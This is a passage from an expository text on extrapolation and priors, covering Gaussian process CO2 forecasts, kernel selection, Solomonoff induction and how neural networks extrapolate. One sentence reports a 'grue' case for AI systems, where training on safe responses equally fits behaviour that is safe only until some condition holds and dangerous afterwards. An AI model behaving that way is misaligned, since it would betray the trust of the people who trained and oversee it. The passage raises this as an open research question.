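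The measured average was about 399.98 ppm in May 2013. By 2023, where the book's forecast ends, the level was about 420 ppm, according to Rasmussen (2024). The refit may have come out low because the growth rate increased. The yearly average for 2003 was about 376 ppm, and Rasmussen later estimated the growth rate at the start of 2002, averaged over a decade, at 1.98 ppm a year. Twenty years of growth at that rate would have brought the level to about 415 ppm, 5 ppm below the measurement. But the rate rose to 2.42 ppm a year at the end of 2014 and 2.68 in the middle of 2025.

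In a newer scikit-learn example, *Forecasting of CO2 level on Mona Loa dataset using Gaussian process regression*, the kernel's long length scale keeps the trend smooth, but nothing in the kernel requires the trend to accelerate or even rise. Far enough past the data, a squared-exponential trend returns to the prior mean, as it did within 3 units in the one-point example. With a length scale of 67 years this return takes generations, but it pulls the forecast down while the growth of carbon dioxide is accelerating.

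Other priors extrapolate the same record differently. Rust, Rotty and Marland (1979), in *Inferences Drawn From Atmospheric Data*, modelled it as the sum of a constant pre-industrial level, an exponential and cycles. With a constant of 280 ppm and an exponential fitted to the 1958 and 2003 levels, the curve reaches about 430 ppm in 2023. The measured level lies between this and the straight line's 415 ppm. Rust and colleagues had a reason for the exponential besides its fit, because its growth rate nearly matched the one they calculated for carbon dioxide production. That is the kind of local fact Norton asks for, and it also means the assumption should be dropped when production stops growing exponentially.

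Rasmussen has since changed his prior. His *Mauna Loa Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Model* (2024) starts from a mean of 280 ppm, the pre-industrial level, and replaces the smooth trend with a sum of random walks that all begin in 1750. The smoothest of them is white noise integrated three times. Its average continuation past the last measurement is a parabola, so it keeps the current growth and acceleration and doesn't drift back to a fixed level. The 2025 edition of his analysis uses this approach and forecasts that carbon dioxide will reach 450 ppm in October 2033, plus or minus 17 months.

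There has been little time to test that forecast. NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* lists 427.87 ppm for July 2025 and 429.12 ppm for July 2026, a rise of only 1.25 ppm. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports measurements by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography that show a rise of 1.8 ppm for May, to 432.0 ppm. Both rises are below the expected 2.68 ppm. But the rise varies from year to year, and the random-walk and noise terms in Rasmussen's model imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 ppm for the change from one July to the next. The May rise is well within two standard deviations of the expected rise, and the July rise is slightly outside. One month does not count against the forecast, but a few more years like this would.

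### Choosing between kernels

So far people have chosen the kernels. A Bayesian learner can also treat the kernel as unknown and let the data choose, using the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the data under a kernel, averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows. For a Gaussian process it has an exact formula. If C stands for K + σ²I and n is the number of observations, then

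log p(**y**) = −½ **y**ᵀC⁻¹**y** − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures how well the data agree with the kernel. The second, which contains the determinant of C, is a penalty that grows with the range of data sets the kernel could have produced. A kernel that could produce almost any data set must spread its probability thinly, so it assigns little to the observed data. This is also why the powers of two were a better hypothesis than the even numbers in the number game.

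In the one-point example, the marginal likelihood can't distinguish the three kernels, because they all have k(1, 1) = 1 and so give the observed 2 the same probability density. Adding measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a second observation of 4 at x = 2 separates them. Given the first point, the linear kernel predicts 3.96 at x = 2 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The squared exponential predicts 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the periodic kernel (with its own length set to 1) predicts 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.98. The linear kernel's marginal likelihood is now about 1,500 times that of the squared exponential and over 3,000 times that of the periodic kernel. If the second value had been 1.2, the linear kernel would have been almost ruled out, but the squared exponential's marginal likelihood would have been only 1.6 times that of the periodic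 kernel.

The same calculation sets the hyperparameters. Rasmussen's tutorial shows that shortening the length scale of a squared-exponential kernel lets a Gaussian process pass almost exactly through every point, and even fit random labels if the length scale is short enough. The marginal likelihood doesn't favour the short length scale, because its penalty for complexity outweighs the closer fit. When the book's analysis is reproduced with the software library george, tuning the hyperparameters raises the log marginal likelihood from −608.9 to −299.2, making the carbon dioxide record about 10¹³⁴ times more probable under the model.

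A computer can also search over the form of the kernel. In *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, Duvenaud and Lloyd (2013) start with a few basic kernels, such as linear, periodic and squared exponential. At each step, their program tries adding or multiplying in another basic kernel, tunes the settings of every candidate, and keeps the one with the best score, which is based on the marginal likelihood. On the Mauna Loa record, it began with a single smooth kernel that extrapolated poorly, and the forecast improved once it added a periodic part. The researchers did not specify that the record is seasonal, but they did include a periodic kernel among the basic ones.

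*Probabilistic Programming with Gaussian Process Memoization* (2015) computes a posterior over kernel structures instead of keeping only the best one. For Mauna Loa, the posterior peaks at a linear, a periodic and a squared-exponential kernel plus white noise, whereas Duvenaud and Lloyd's search had used a rational quadratic term. Such structures are hard to tell apart over the measured decades, but their forecasts eventually diverge, because a trend with a linear term continues in a straight line forever, while the trend in Rasmussen and Williams's book returns to its mean.

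### Kernels that no record can separate

The data sometimes provide only weak evidence for one kernel over another, and sometimes they can't provide any. For example, we can modify the book's kernel by changing the dates before applying it. Dates up to the end of 2003 stay the same, and each later date is replaced by its mirror image, so one year after the end of 2003 becomes one year before it. The result is still a valid kernel. It agrees with the original on every pair of dates in the record, so the matrix C and the marginal likelihood are exactly the same. But the forecast for the middle of 2023 is now the model's estimate for the middle of 1984, about 345 ppm.

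This is Goodman's "grue" in the form of a kernel. The complexity penalty is the same for the original and mirrored kernels, because it depends only on the observed dates. After 46 years of data, the odds between them are still whatever a learner assigned in 1958. The measurements of 2004 would have refuted this mirror, but not one placed at the end of 2004. An automated search avoids the problem because its list of basic kernels and its rules for combining them contain no mirrors. Duvenaud and Lloyd chose these before the program received any data. To reject mirrors on principle, a learner needs a prior over kernels that gives less weight to those with extra clauses in their definitions.

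The scikit-learn example refits the book's kernel to data from 1958 to 2001. Its trend has an amplitude of 34.4 ppm and a length scale of 41.8 years, compared with 66 ppm and 67 years in the book. Both fits describe the measured decades well, but the trend with the shorter length scale returns to its mean sooner. The example describes its predictions as "very confident" until around 2015.

### What the error band means

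If the true function came from the prior, with this kernel and these settings, then given the data there is a 95 per cent chance that its value at a particular date lies inside the 95 per cent band. The calculation does not account for the possibility that the kernel is wrong. In the one-point example, the linear kernel predicts 8 and the periodic kernel predicts 2, each with a standard deviation of zero. At least one of these predictions is wrong, but we cannot tell which from the calculation.

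In practice the band usually leaves out uncertainty about the hyperparameters. A full Bayesian treatment would average the forecasts over all plausible values, but the common shortcut is to find the best values and treat them as known. If the trend's length scale is as uncertain as the two fits suggest, a band computed from a single length scale is probably too narrow, especially far from the data.

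Rasmussen's two editions show how much the uncertainty band can depend on the model. In July 2024 he estimated the growth rate at the start of 2002 as 1.935 ppm a year, plus or minus 0.009. A year later he gave 1.976, plus or minus 0.041. The two estimates differ by more than four times the old margin. The measurements around 2002 were more than 20 years old by then, so new data can hardly explain the shift. The description of his current model is dated September 2024, between the two editions, so a change of prior is the likely reason. The estimate shifted even though 2002 is in the middle of the record, where measurements on both sides constrain the curve.

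We can check parts of a prior against outside information. Rasmussen's current model estimates a noise level of 0.23 ppm from the record alone. This agrees well with the uncertainties stated by the data's suppliers, which the model doesn't use. The agreement is good evidence for the noise term, but it doesn't support the trend term, which matters most for a forecast ten years ahead. Only later measurements can test the trend term.

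The forecast of 450 ppm also depends on a condition that no kernel in the model represents. Rasmussen writes that the level will be reached between the summers of 2032 and 2035 with 95 per cent confidence "unless drastic, immediate action is taken". The model's only input is the date. If governments cut emissions sharply, the forecast will fail even though the arithmetic was correct. The confidence band does not include the probability of such cuts. To estimate it, a modeller would have to add emissions as a second input, along with a prior over what governments will do.

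## Predicting a bit sequence with every computer program

A learner that doesn't exclude mirrored calendars and other oddities in advance has to give them some weight and needs a rule for how much. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a rule in 1964. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are computer programs, and shorter programs get more weight. The data are a sequence of zeros and ones, and the learner assigns a probability to each next bit before seeing it. The method applies widely because we can write almost any record as a string of bits.

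### The cost of mixing predictors

The method rests on a simple fact about averages of predictors. Take a list of predictors, each of which turns the bits so far into probabilities for the next one. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the bits of x in turn. Give each predictor a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to at most 1, and define the mixture

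ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

The mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is the posterior predictive again, because each new bit multiplies a predictor's weight by the probability the predictor had given that bit.

We score predictions by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, and certainty costs nothing if it was right. Over a whole sequence the losses add up to −log₂ of the sequence's probability. None of the terms in the mixture is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of them, wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

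loss of ξ on x − loss of νᵢ on x ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

The bound holds for every sequence, with no assumption about how it arose, whereas the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation needed independent draws from one source. The bound also does not grow with the sequence's length. With a million equally weighted predictors, the mixture's total loss is never more than 20 bits above that of the best predictor.

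Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss and has weight 1/2, and another assigns probability 1 to the sequence 010101… and has weight 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. We leave the rest of the weight unused, which the bound allows. If the bits do alternate, the numbers change as follows.

| Alternating bits seen | Coin's weight × probability | Alternator's weight × probability | Mixture's probability that the next bit alternates |
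|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.501 |
| 5 | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.529 |
| 9 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.75 |
| 14 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.985 |
| 19 | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.9995 |

After nine bits the two predictors have equal weight, so the mixture averages the coin's 0.5 and the alternator's 1 to get 0.75. After 19 bits the alternator has 1024 times the coin's weight. On an endless alternating sequence, the mixture's total loss is about nine bits, within the bound of ten. Eight of those nine bits are lost in the first nine steps.

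Suppose the pattern breaks at the twentieth bit. The mixture had given this a probability of 1/2050, so its loss on that step is 11 bits. This brings its total loss to 20.003 bits, against the coin's 20. The bound holds comfortably, because the mixture had accumulated less loss than the coin while the alternation lasted. But a bound on the total hardly limits the error at the step where the pattern fails, and in extrapolation we may care most about that step.

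### Coin flips that write programs

Solomonoff's prior extends the list to everything a computer can do. Take a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. The chance that the first bits spell out a particular program p of length |p| is 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The alternator's weight of 2⁻¹⁰ would be right for a ten-bit program. The prior probability of a sequence that begins with x is

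M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more. We count each program only up to the last bit the machine needs to read before it has printed x. The length of the shortest such program is, with small differences between definitions, the Kolmogorov complexity of x. A sequence therefore gets a high prior probability if some short program prints it, or if many somewhat longer ones do.

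This list also includes a short program that copies the rest of its random input to the output, which is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each bit. Because of this program, M's total loss on any sequence is at most the sequence's length plus a constant, so M never does much worse than guessing.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the preference for short programs with two Python programs. One prints zeros forever. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and it needs a counter, which makes it about 40 characters longer. At eight bits a character, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2³²⁰. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but a learner with these weights is practically certain that the next bit is 0. The same reasoning would favour green over grue and the ordinary calendar over the mirrored one.

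Levin (1971), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, closed a gap in Solomonoff's construction. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. No general procedure can identify them all in advance, so we can't exclude them. M(x0) and M(x1) may therefore add up to less than M(x), and the difference is the weight of programs that print x and then nothing more. Levin accepted these defective probabilities, called semi-measures, and worked with them.

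We can see the reason for accepting them with ordinary functions. If a program could list all the computable functions that have a value for every whole number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, we could compute g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function would differ from every function on the list, even though it should be on the list too. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that have no value for some inputs, because fₙ(n) might then not exist. Similarly, *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* notes that there is no universal computable measure, but there is a universal semi-measure that a computer can approach from below. To approach M(x), we run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) whenever one of them prints x. The running total never falls and has M(x) as its limit, but we never know how much is still missing.

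### Convergence, and the length of an interpreter

Suppose a computable random process generates the bits and has weight w in the mixture. At each step, the mixture's expected extra loss compared with the true process is never negative, and it is zero only if the two give the same probabilities. These extra losses sum to at most log₂(1/w), so they must shrink towards zero. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, their average over the first million bits is at most a thousandth of a bit per step. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) derives the same result from this decomposition and concludes that the predictions become reliable when the observed bits outnumber those in the generating program by a wide enough margin.

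*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stronger version, in which the predictor's probabilities for the entire future, not only the next bit, converge to those of any computable source. This convergence has probability 1, which still allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik prove in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* that some versions of M fail to converge on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness.

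The prior also depends on the machine. Suppose U and V are both universal. Then U can run any program written for V if we put an interpreter for V in front of it. If that interpreter is c bits long, we have for every sequence x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity on each machine. This is the invariance theorem. For predictions, it means that U's total loss exceeds V's by at most about c bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the bound in this form, as the length of the program that makes one machine imitate another.

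The theorem is more reassuring if we choose the machines before we see the data. If we fix two machines with interpreters of 1,000 bits and then observe a million bits, the difference averages at most a thousandth of a bit per step. But if the data are ten zeros, the theorem rules out almost nothing. Neth describes a "gruesome" machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" is the short program and "zeros forever" the long one, so a learner who uses that machine expects a 1 next. Sterkenburg adds that if we choose two machines after seeing a sequence, its complexities on them can differ by any amount.

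*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. It answers that this is a problem only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen ours by putting everything we already know in front of it. A machine's weights add up to at most 1, so at most a thousand switching points can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and the combined weight of all switches still to come shrinks towards zero as the zeros continue. "Zeros forever" keeps its weight, so it eventually outweighs them on any machine. Goodman's emeralds are a harder case, because his time T could fall among the early switches to which some machines give a large weight.

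### Putnam's sequence

The convergence result assumes a computable source, and Sterkenburg points out that we have no easy way to judge whether nature is computable. He therefore considers a more modest aim, a predictor that does nearly as well as any predictor we could use. Computability is a natural restriction here because we can only use methods we can compute. A mixture over all computable predictors would achieve this aim by the bound above. But the mixture would also have to be computable, and Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that this is impossible.

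To prove this, let p be any computable predictor. We compute p's probabilities for the first bit and choose a bit to which it gives at most 1/2, then do the same for each later bit, given the bits already chosen. The resulting sequence is computable because every step is. But p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never converges and loses at least one bit at every step, whereas a predictor that runs the same construction loses nothing.

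For the mixture of the coin and the alternator, the sequence begins with 1, because the mixture gives 0 a slightly higher probability. This eliminates the alternator. Every later step is a tie, so if we break ties by choosing 0, the rest of the sequence is all zeros. The mixture keeps giving each zero a probability of 1/2. We could add a predictor for this sequence, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that the enlarged mixture fails to predict. The construction applies to every computable learner, including any neural network that outputs probabilities.

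Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because nobody can compute it. Even approximating it is harder than approximating M. Each prediction is a ratio M(x1)/M(x), and as our estimates of both parts rise toward their true values, the ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's construction to show that no procedure can approach the predictions from below. If one could, we could print ones until the rising estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat. That sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give every 0 a probability below 1/2, even though it is supposed to converge on all computable sequences. We can only compute a series of estimates that converges to the right value, with no guarantee that the next estimate is better than the last.

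Anyone who needs a prediction today must stop the estimates at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth argues that this leaves defenders of M with a dilemma, because their answers to two objections conflict. They answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all versions of M converge, and the objection about incomputability by saying that we can use approximations. But two computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge, since each may give probability zero to a sequence that the other allows. Shared evidence may even drive them further apart.

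The approximations are also slow. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that runs all programs at once and gives each program of length n a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. To match a competing program 100 bits long, it may need about 10³⁰ times that program's running time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* gives an efficient version, but it assumes that we can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints the data within a time limit. Another approach is to train networks to imitate the predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how robust these imitations are.

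### Does the preference for short programs matter?

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the main result of Solomonoff's theory, though advocates often present the theory as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that the convergence proof needs only dominance, meaning that ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for some positive weight wᵢ. If we swapped the weights of the alternator and some complicated thousand-bit program, the new mixture would still converge on every computable source. The paper also shows that the priors we get from random programs are exactly those we get by mixing all the semi-measures that Levin allowed. These mixtures allow a wide choice of weights, which need not follow anyone's idea of simplicity.

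Any infinite list of positive weights with a finite sum must approach zero, so most long programs get little weight under any such scheme. This still leaves the order open, and a gruesome machine puts "ten zeros, then ones" near the top. The weights affect how soon the predictor learns, since it may incur ten bits of extra loss on a source with weight 2⁻¹⁰ and a thousand on one with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A learner that favours short programs on an ordinary machine will therefore do better early on if the sources it meets have short programs on that machine, but that is an assumption about the world and doesn't follow from the theorem. I think Sterkenburg is right here, and the point matters more in extrapolation than elsewhere because the early predictions are often the only ones.

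He also asks why we shouldn't mix all the computable measures if we are willing to accept an incomputable predictor. That mixture gives proper probabilities and converges on the same sources. He observes that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor for a suitable machine and time limit. Advice to treat the predictor as an ideal and approximate it therefore rules out no method until someone argues for a particular machine, and such an argument looks much like an argument for an ordinary inductive bias.

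### Simplicity relative to what we already have

Ebtekar and colleagues published a reply in September 2026. They accept that simplicity is relative to a language and that we can describe any prior as a preference for short codes by giving likelier sequences shorter codes. As an alternative to absolute simplicity, they draw on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction, which applies induction to prediction methods by relying on the available ones with good track records. Schurz claims that this does nearly as well as the best available method in whatever world we are in, though all of them may do badly there. The bound for mixtures is a result of this kind, and it doesn't assume that past success will continue.

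On this view, it doesn't matter if a learner does worse than a method that nobody could have used, such as a program that happens to contain next year's football results. A method is accessible if a short program can obtain it from what we already have. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a one-line command. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the universal machine a second input, q, which holds all the information available at the start. They call the machine together with q the information vantage point. Running random programs on this machine defines a prior M^q, in which a program's length is measured with q already available.

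Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival whose code is p. On every sequence x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ] + constant

where M^(p,q) is the same prior for a machine that can also read the rival's code. The logarithm measures how many bits of information about x the code contains beyond those in q. If x is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses and p contains the record, that is about 1,000 bits. If p is a short training program followed by a billion random starting values for a network, it is close to zero, even though the code is enormous. The bound for mixtures would have allowed for the rival's entire length, so the new theorem is a real improvement for large rivals.

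A second theorem limits how much information about x such a rival's code can contain beyond what q provides. If a program r with access to q and random numbers writes the code, the expected amount is at most the length of r plus a constant. The probability of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. Anyone who wants to outperform M^q by a wide margin must therefore bring in information that q lacks.

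This partly settles the choice of machine. A learner with a reason to prefer some programming language can put an interpreter for it in q, where a short program can call it, and the choice of the underlying machine then matters little. Norton's local facts can also go in q. A learner whose q contains the chemistry of bismuth needs only a short program to predict the next melting point. The theorem does not refute the count over series of problems, in which past success was worthless as evidence, but it shows that no accessible method escapes that count any better.

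But the reply doesn't remove the subjectivity. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a finite q is just another universal machine, so choosing q still amounts to choosing a prior. The choice now describes the learner's situation, though, which we can investigate. Even then, using the same information differently can change the prediction. Suppose someone has seen a long run of zeros. If the run counts as the beginning of the sequence, the probability of a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the run is in q and a new sequence begins, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive value however long the run was, because the predictor must now also compete with other predictors that are judged on the new sequence alone.

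M^q is also as incomputable as M, and the theorem applies only to log loss. If a learner must predict either 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both programs are very short and contain almost no information about the sequence, so no similar bound can hold.

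For a single extrapolation, the constant may be the most serious gap. In the puzzle of the three values, the answer at 0 is one of 19 possibilities, so identifying it takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, bits. A slack of five bits would allow M^q to give the right answer a probability of 1/32, less than the 1/19 chance of guessing it at random, even if a rival predictor were certain of it. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a suitable machine keeps the constants small, but they acknowledge that M^q may still predict badly. They guarantee only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better over the whole sequence. They also give a version of grue for AI systems, in which training on safe responses is equally training on responses that are safe while some condition holds and dangerous afterwards. They leave applying their theory to such cases for future work.

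### Every predictor has a prior

Solomonoff's predictor is explicitly Bayesian, but predictors that nobody designed to be Bayesian can be described the same way. Any rule that gives probabilities for the next bit after every possible sequence, and never gives a bit probability zero, defines a prior over sequences. The prior probability of a sequence is the product of the rule's predictions along it, as in the definition of νᵢ(x). Updating this prior by Bayes' rule, which means removing the sequences that disagree with the data and rescaling the rest, gives back the rule's own predictions. Sterkenburg notes this correspondence between predictors and measures. It holds for every such rule, including rules that look like the opposite of learning.

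For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 0 the probability (number of zeros so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). A contrary rule puts the number of ones in place of the number of zeros, so it expects whichever bit has been rarer. After two zeros, Laplace's rule gives a third zero a probability of 3/4, and the contrary rule gives it 1/4. Their priors over the first three bits are:

| Sequence | Laplace's rule | Contrary rule |
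|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 (each) | 6/24 | 1/24 |
| 001 or 110 (each) | 2/24 | 3/24 |
| 010 or 101 (each) | 2/24 | 4/24 |
| 011 or 100 (each) | 2/24 | 4/24 |

Both columns add up to 1 when we count each sequence separately, and both rules are exact Bayesian updates of their priors. Calling a sequential predictor "Bayesian" therefore doesn't tell us whether it expects patterns to continue or reverse. The test suggested for the LessWrong commenter's claim, that one prior should account for many different sets of data, is also weaker if any distribution over sequences can be the prior, because one prior then accounts for everything a fixed sequential rule does.

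The claim is more informative if the prior is narrower. Laplace's rule follows if the bits are tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely at the start. Under any prior over coin biases, sequences of the same length with the same number of zeros must have the same probability, because the order of the tosses carries no information. The contrary rule assigns probability 3/24 to 001 and 4/24 to 010, so no prior over biases produces it.

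We can run a similar check on a learner that we can question about inputs in any order, such as a model that predicts one value from another. We ask for its probability of a value at one input, tell it that value, and ask for its probability of a value at a second input. Then we start again and ask about the same values in the opposite order. If the answers come from a single prior over functions, the product of the two probabilities must be the same both times. A learner that was not built to be Bayesian can easily fail this check.

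## Small neural networks outside their training range

Neural networks are learners of this kind, since nobody writes a prior into them. The units in many networks are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Two of them are enough for an example we can check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, so f(x) = x. Above 1 the second unit is active too, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which matches one cycle of a triangle wave with period 2. At x = 5 the triangle wave equals 1, but f(5) = 2 − 5 = −3.

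A ReLU unit can bend the output only where the unit's input crosses zero. The two bends of f are at 0 and 1. Past the last bend, every unit stays on or stays off, so f is a straight line that falls by 1 each time x increases by 1. A third unit, 2 ReLU(x − 2), would extend the match to x = 3. But training on data from 0 to 2 doesn't favor adding it, because it outputs zero at every training input. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its effect on the training error, so if a network starts with such a unit, training doesn't change it. Any bend it makes at x = 2 comes from the random starting weights.

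### Straight lines in every direction

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that trained ReLU networks with any number of inputs become nearly linear far from the origin along any fixed direction. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that are infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps on the squared error. As the distance t from the origin grows, the slope of the output approaches a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and this constant shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t.

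The rate at which a network becomes straight depends on where its random units bend. If a unit's weights and bias are independent standard normal draws, the chance that it switches on or off beyond distance t in a given direction is arctan(1/t)/π. That is 25 per cent for t = 1, 3.2 per cent for t = 10 and 0.3 per cent for t = 100. Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes straight, but that alone doesn't rule out bends far past the data.

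Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they fitted straight lines to the output along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training region to about ten times its radius beyond that edge. More than 96 per cent of the fits had an R² above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because a parabola centred on the origin would have an R² of about 0.96 over the same stretch. Stronger evidence is that the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They had 20,000 training examples with every input coordinate between −1 and 1, and the tests went out to as far as 10. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has a kink at zero but is straight in every direction from the origin.

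A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. The single unit ReLU(x) fits y = x perfectly if all the training inputs are positive, but at x = −3 it outputs 0 instead of −3. Xu and colleagues proved that their infinitely wide network converges to a linear target, as examples accumulate, if the training region contains points in every direction from the origin. For d inputs, 2d examples can be enough, with one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. Ordinary linear regression would need only d, because it fits only linear functions. When the researchers held one input at 0.1 during training, or allowed some inputs only positive values, the errors outside the range were much larger. They compare this with a collection of pictures in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features never occur and the data don't determine the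 output for them.

### Very wide networks as kernel methods

When a network is infinitely wide, its architecture and starting weights act as a literal prior. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that such a network, before training, is a draw from a Gaussian process. Its output is the sum of small contributions from a huge number of independent random units, so by the central limit theorem its values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel K(x, x′) is the average product of a unit's outputs at the two inputs, and it depends on the type of unit, the number of layers and the spread of the starting weights. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) notes that we can compute the exact Bayesian posterior from this prior, using the same formulas as for carbon dioxide.

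Gradient descent depends on a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. A training step that corrects the output at x′ changes the weights, which also changes the output at x. Θ measures this side effect. It is the sum, over all weights, of the output's sensitivity to the weight at x times its sensitivity to the same weight at x′. Θ changes during training in a finite network but stays fixed at infinite width, where *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows that training follows the equations of a linear model. In this limit, the fully trained network's predictions, averaged over random starts, are the posterior means of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ and no measurement noise.

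The one-point example, where we observe 2 at x = 1 and predict the value at x = 4, shows how the two kernels differ. For one infinitely wide layer of ReLU units with standard normal weights and biases, K(1, 1) = 1, K(4, 1) = 2.55 and K(4, 4) = 8.5. For the same layer, Θ(1, 1) = 2, Θ(4, 1) = 4.62 and Θ(4, 4) = 17. The table shows what a large collection of such networks would predict after training from different random starts.

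| Weights that training changes | Average prediction at 4 | Standard deviation across networks | Posterior standard deviation for the same kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only (kernel K) | 5.09 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| All (kernel Θ) | 4.62 | 1.44 | 2.52 |

If training changes only the output layer, each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) adds that stopping early leaves the networks somewhere between the prior and the posterior. If training changes all the weights, the networks' average is still a posterior mean, but their spread is no longer that of a matching posterior, because the networks start as draws with kernel K and training corrects them according to Θ. At x = 4, the disagreement between fully trained networks is more than 40 per cent smaller than the uncertainty given by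 the posterior for Θ.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proposes adding a random function to each network before training to supply the missing variance. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) confirms that without a change like this, a collection of trained networks is not a sample from a posterior.

The choice between the kernels may matter little within the range of the training data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the average losses of the Bayesian method and full gradient descent agree extremely well at infinite width. The paper also notes that finite networks trained by gradient descent don't perform exact Bayesian inference. Their kernel changes as they learn, so we can't write down their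 prior from the design alone.

The straight lines also appear in the one-point example. The average prediction of the fully trained networks rises by 0.90 between x = 4 and x = 5, and its slope approaches 0.91 far to the right and 0.09 far to the left. The prior in this limit is fixed before training and favours functions that straighten out, so the network would not continue a triangle wave even after training on a hundred periods. The Bayesian account succeeds in one respect, because this fixed prior gives the right average prediction for any data. But only the posterior mean matches, and the network reaches it without storing or updating probabilities for hypotheses.

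### Building in the missing bends

If a network extrapolates only straight lines well, we can try to build the curved part of the problem into it and leave it a linear part to learn. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain the success of graph neural networks. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes these as networks that work on points, called nodes, joined by edges. Each node holds a list of numbers. In every round, a small network computes messages from a node's neighbours, and the combined messages are used to update the node's list. A final step combines all the nodes' lists into one answer.

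Finding the shortest route to a node shows how this helps. The distance to a node is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 7, with edges of length 4 and 1, the node's distance is 7, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 7 + 1. If a graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, the small network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. If the graph network adds the messages instead, as is more common, the small network has to learn the minimum too. Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths up to 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with edge lengths up to 10. The version with the minimum built in extrapolated better, although the difference was much smaller inside the training range.

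The training graphs also have to be varied enough. One task was to find the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. A network with a built-in maximum extrapolated well on this task after training on trees or random graphs, but did worse after training on cycles, where every node has exactly two neighbours.

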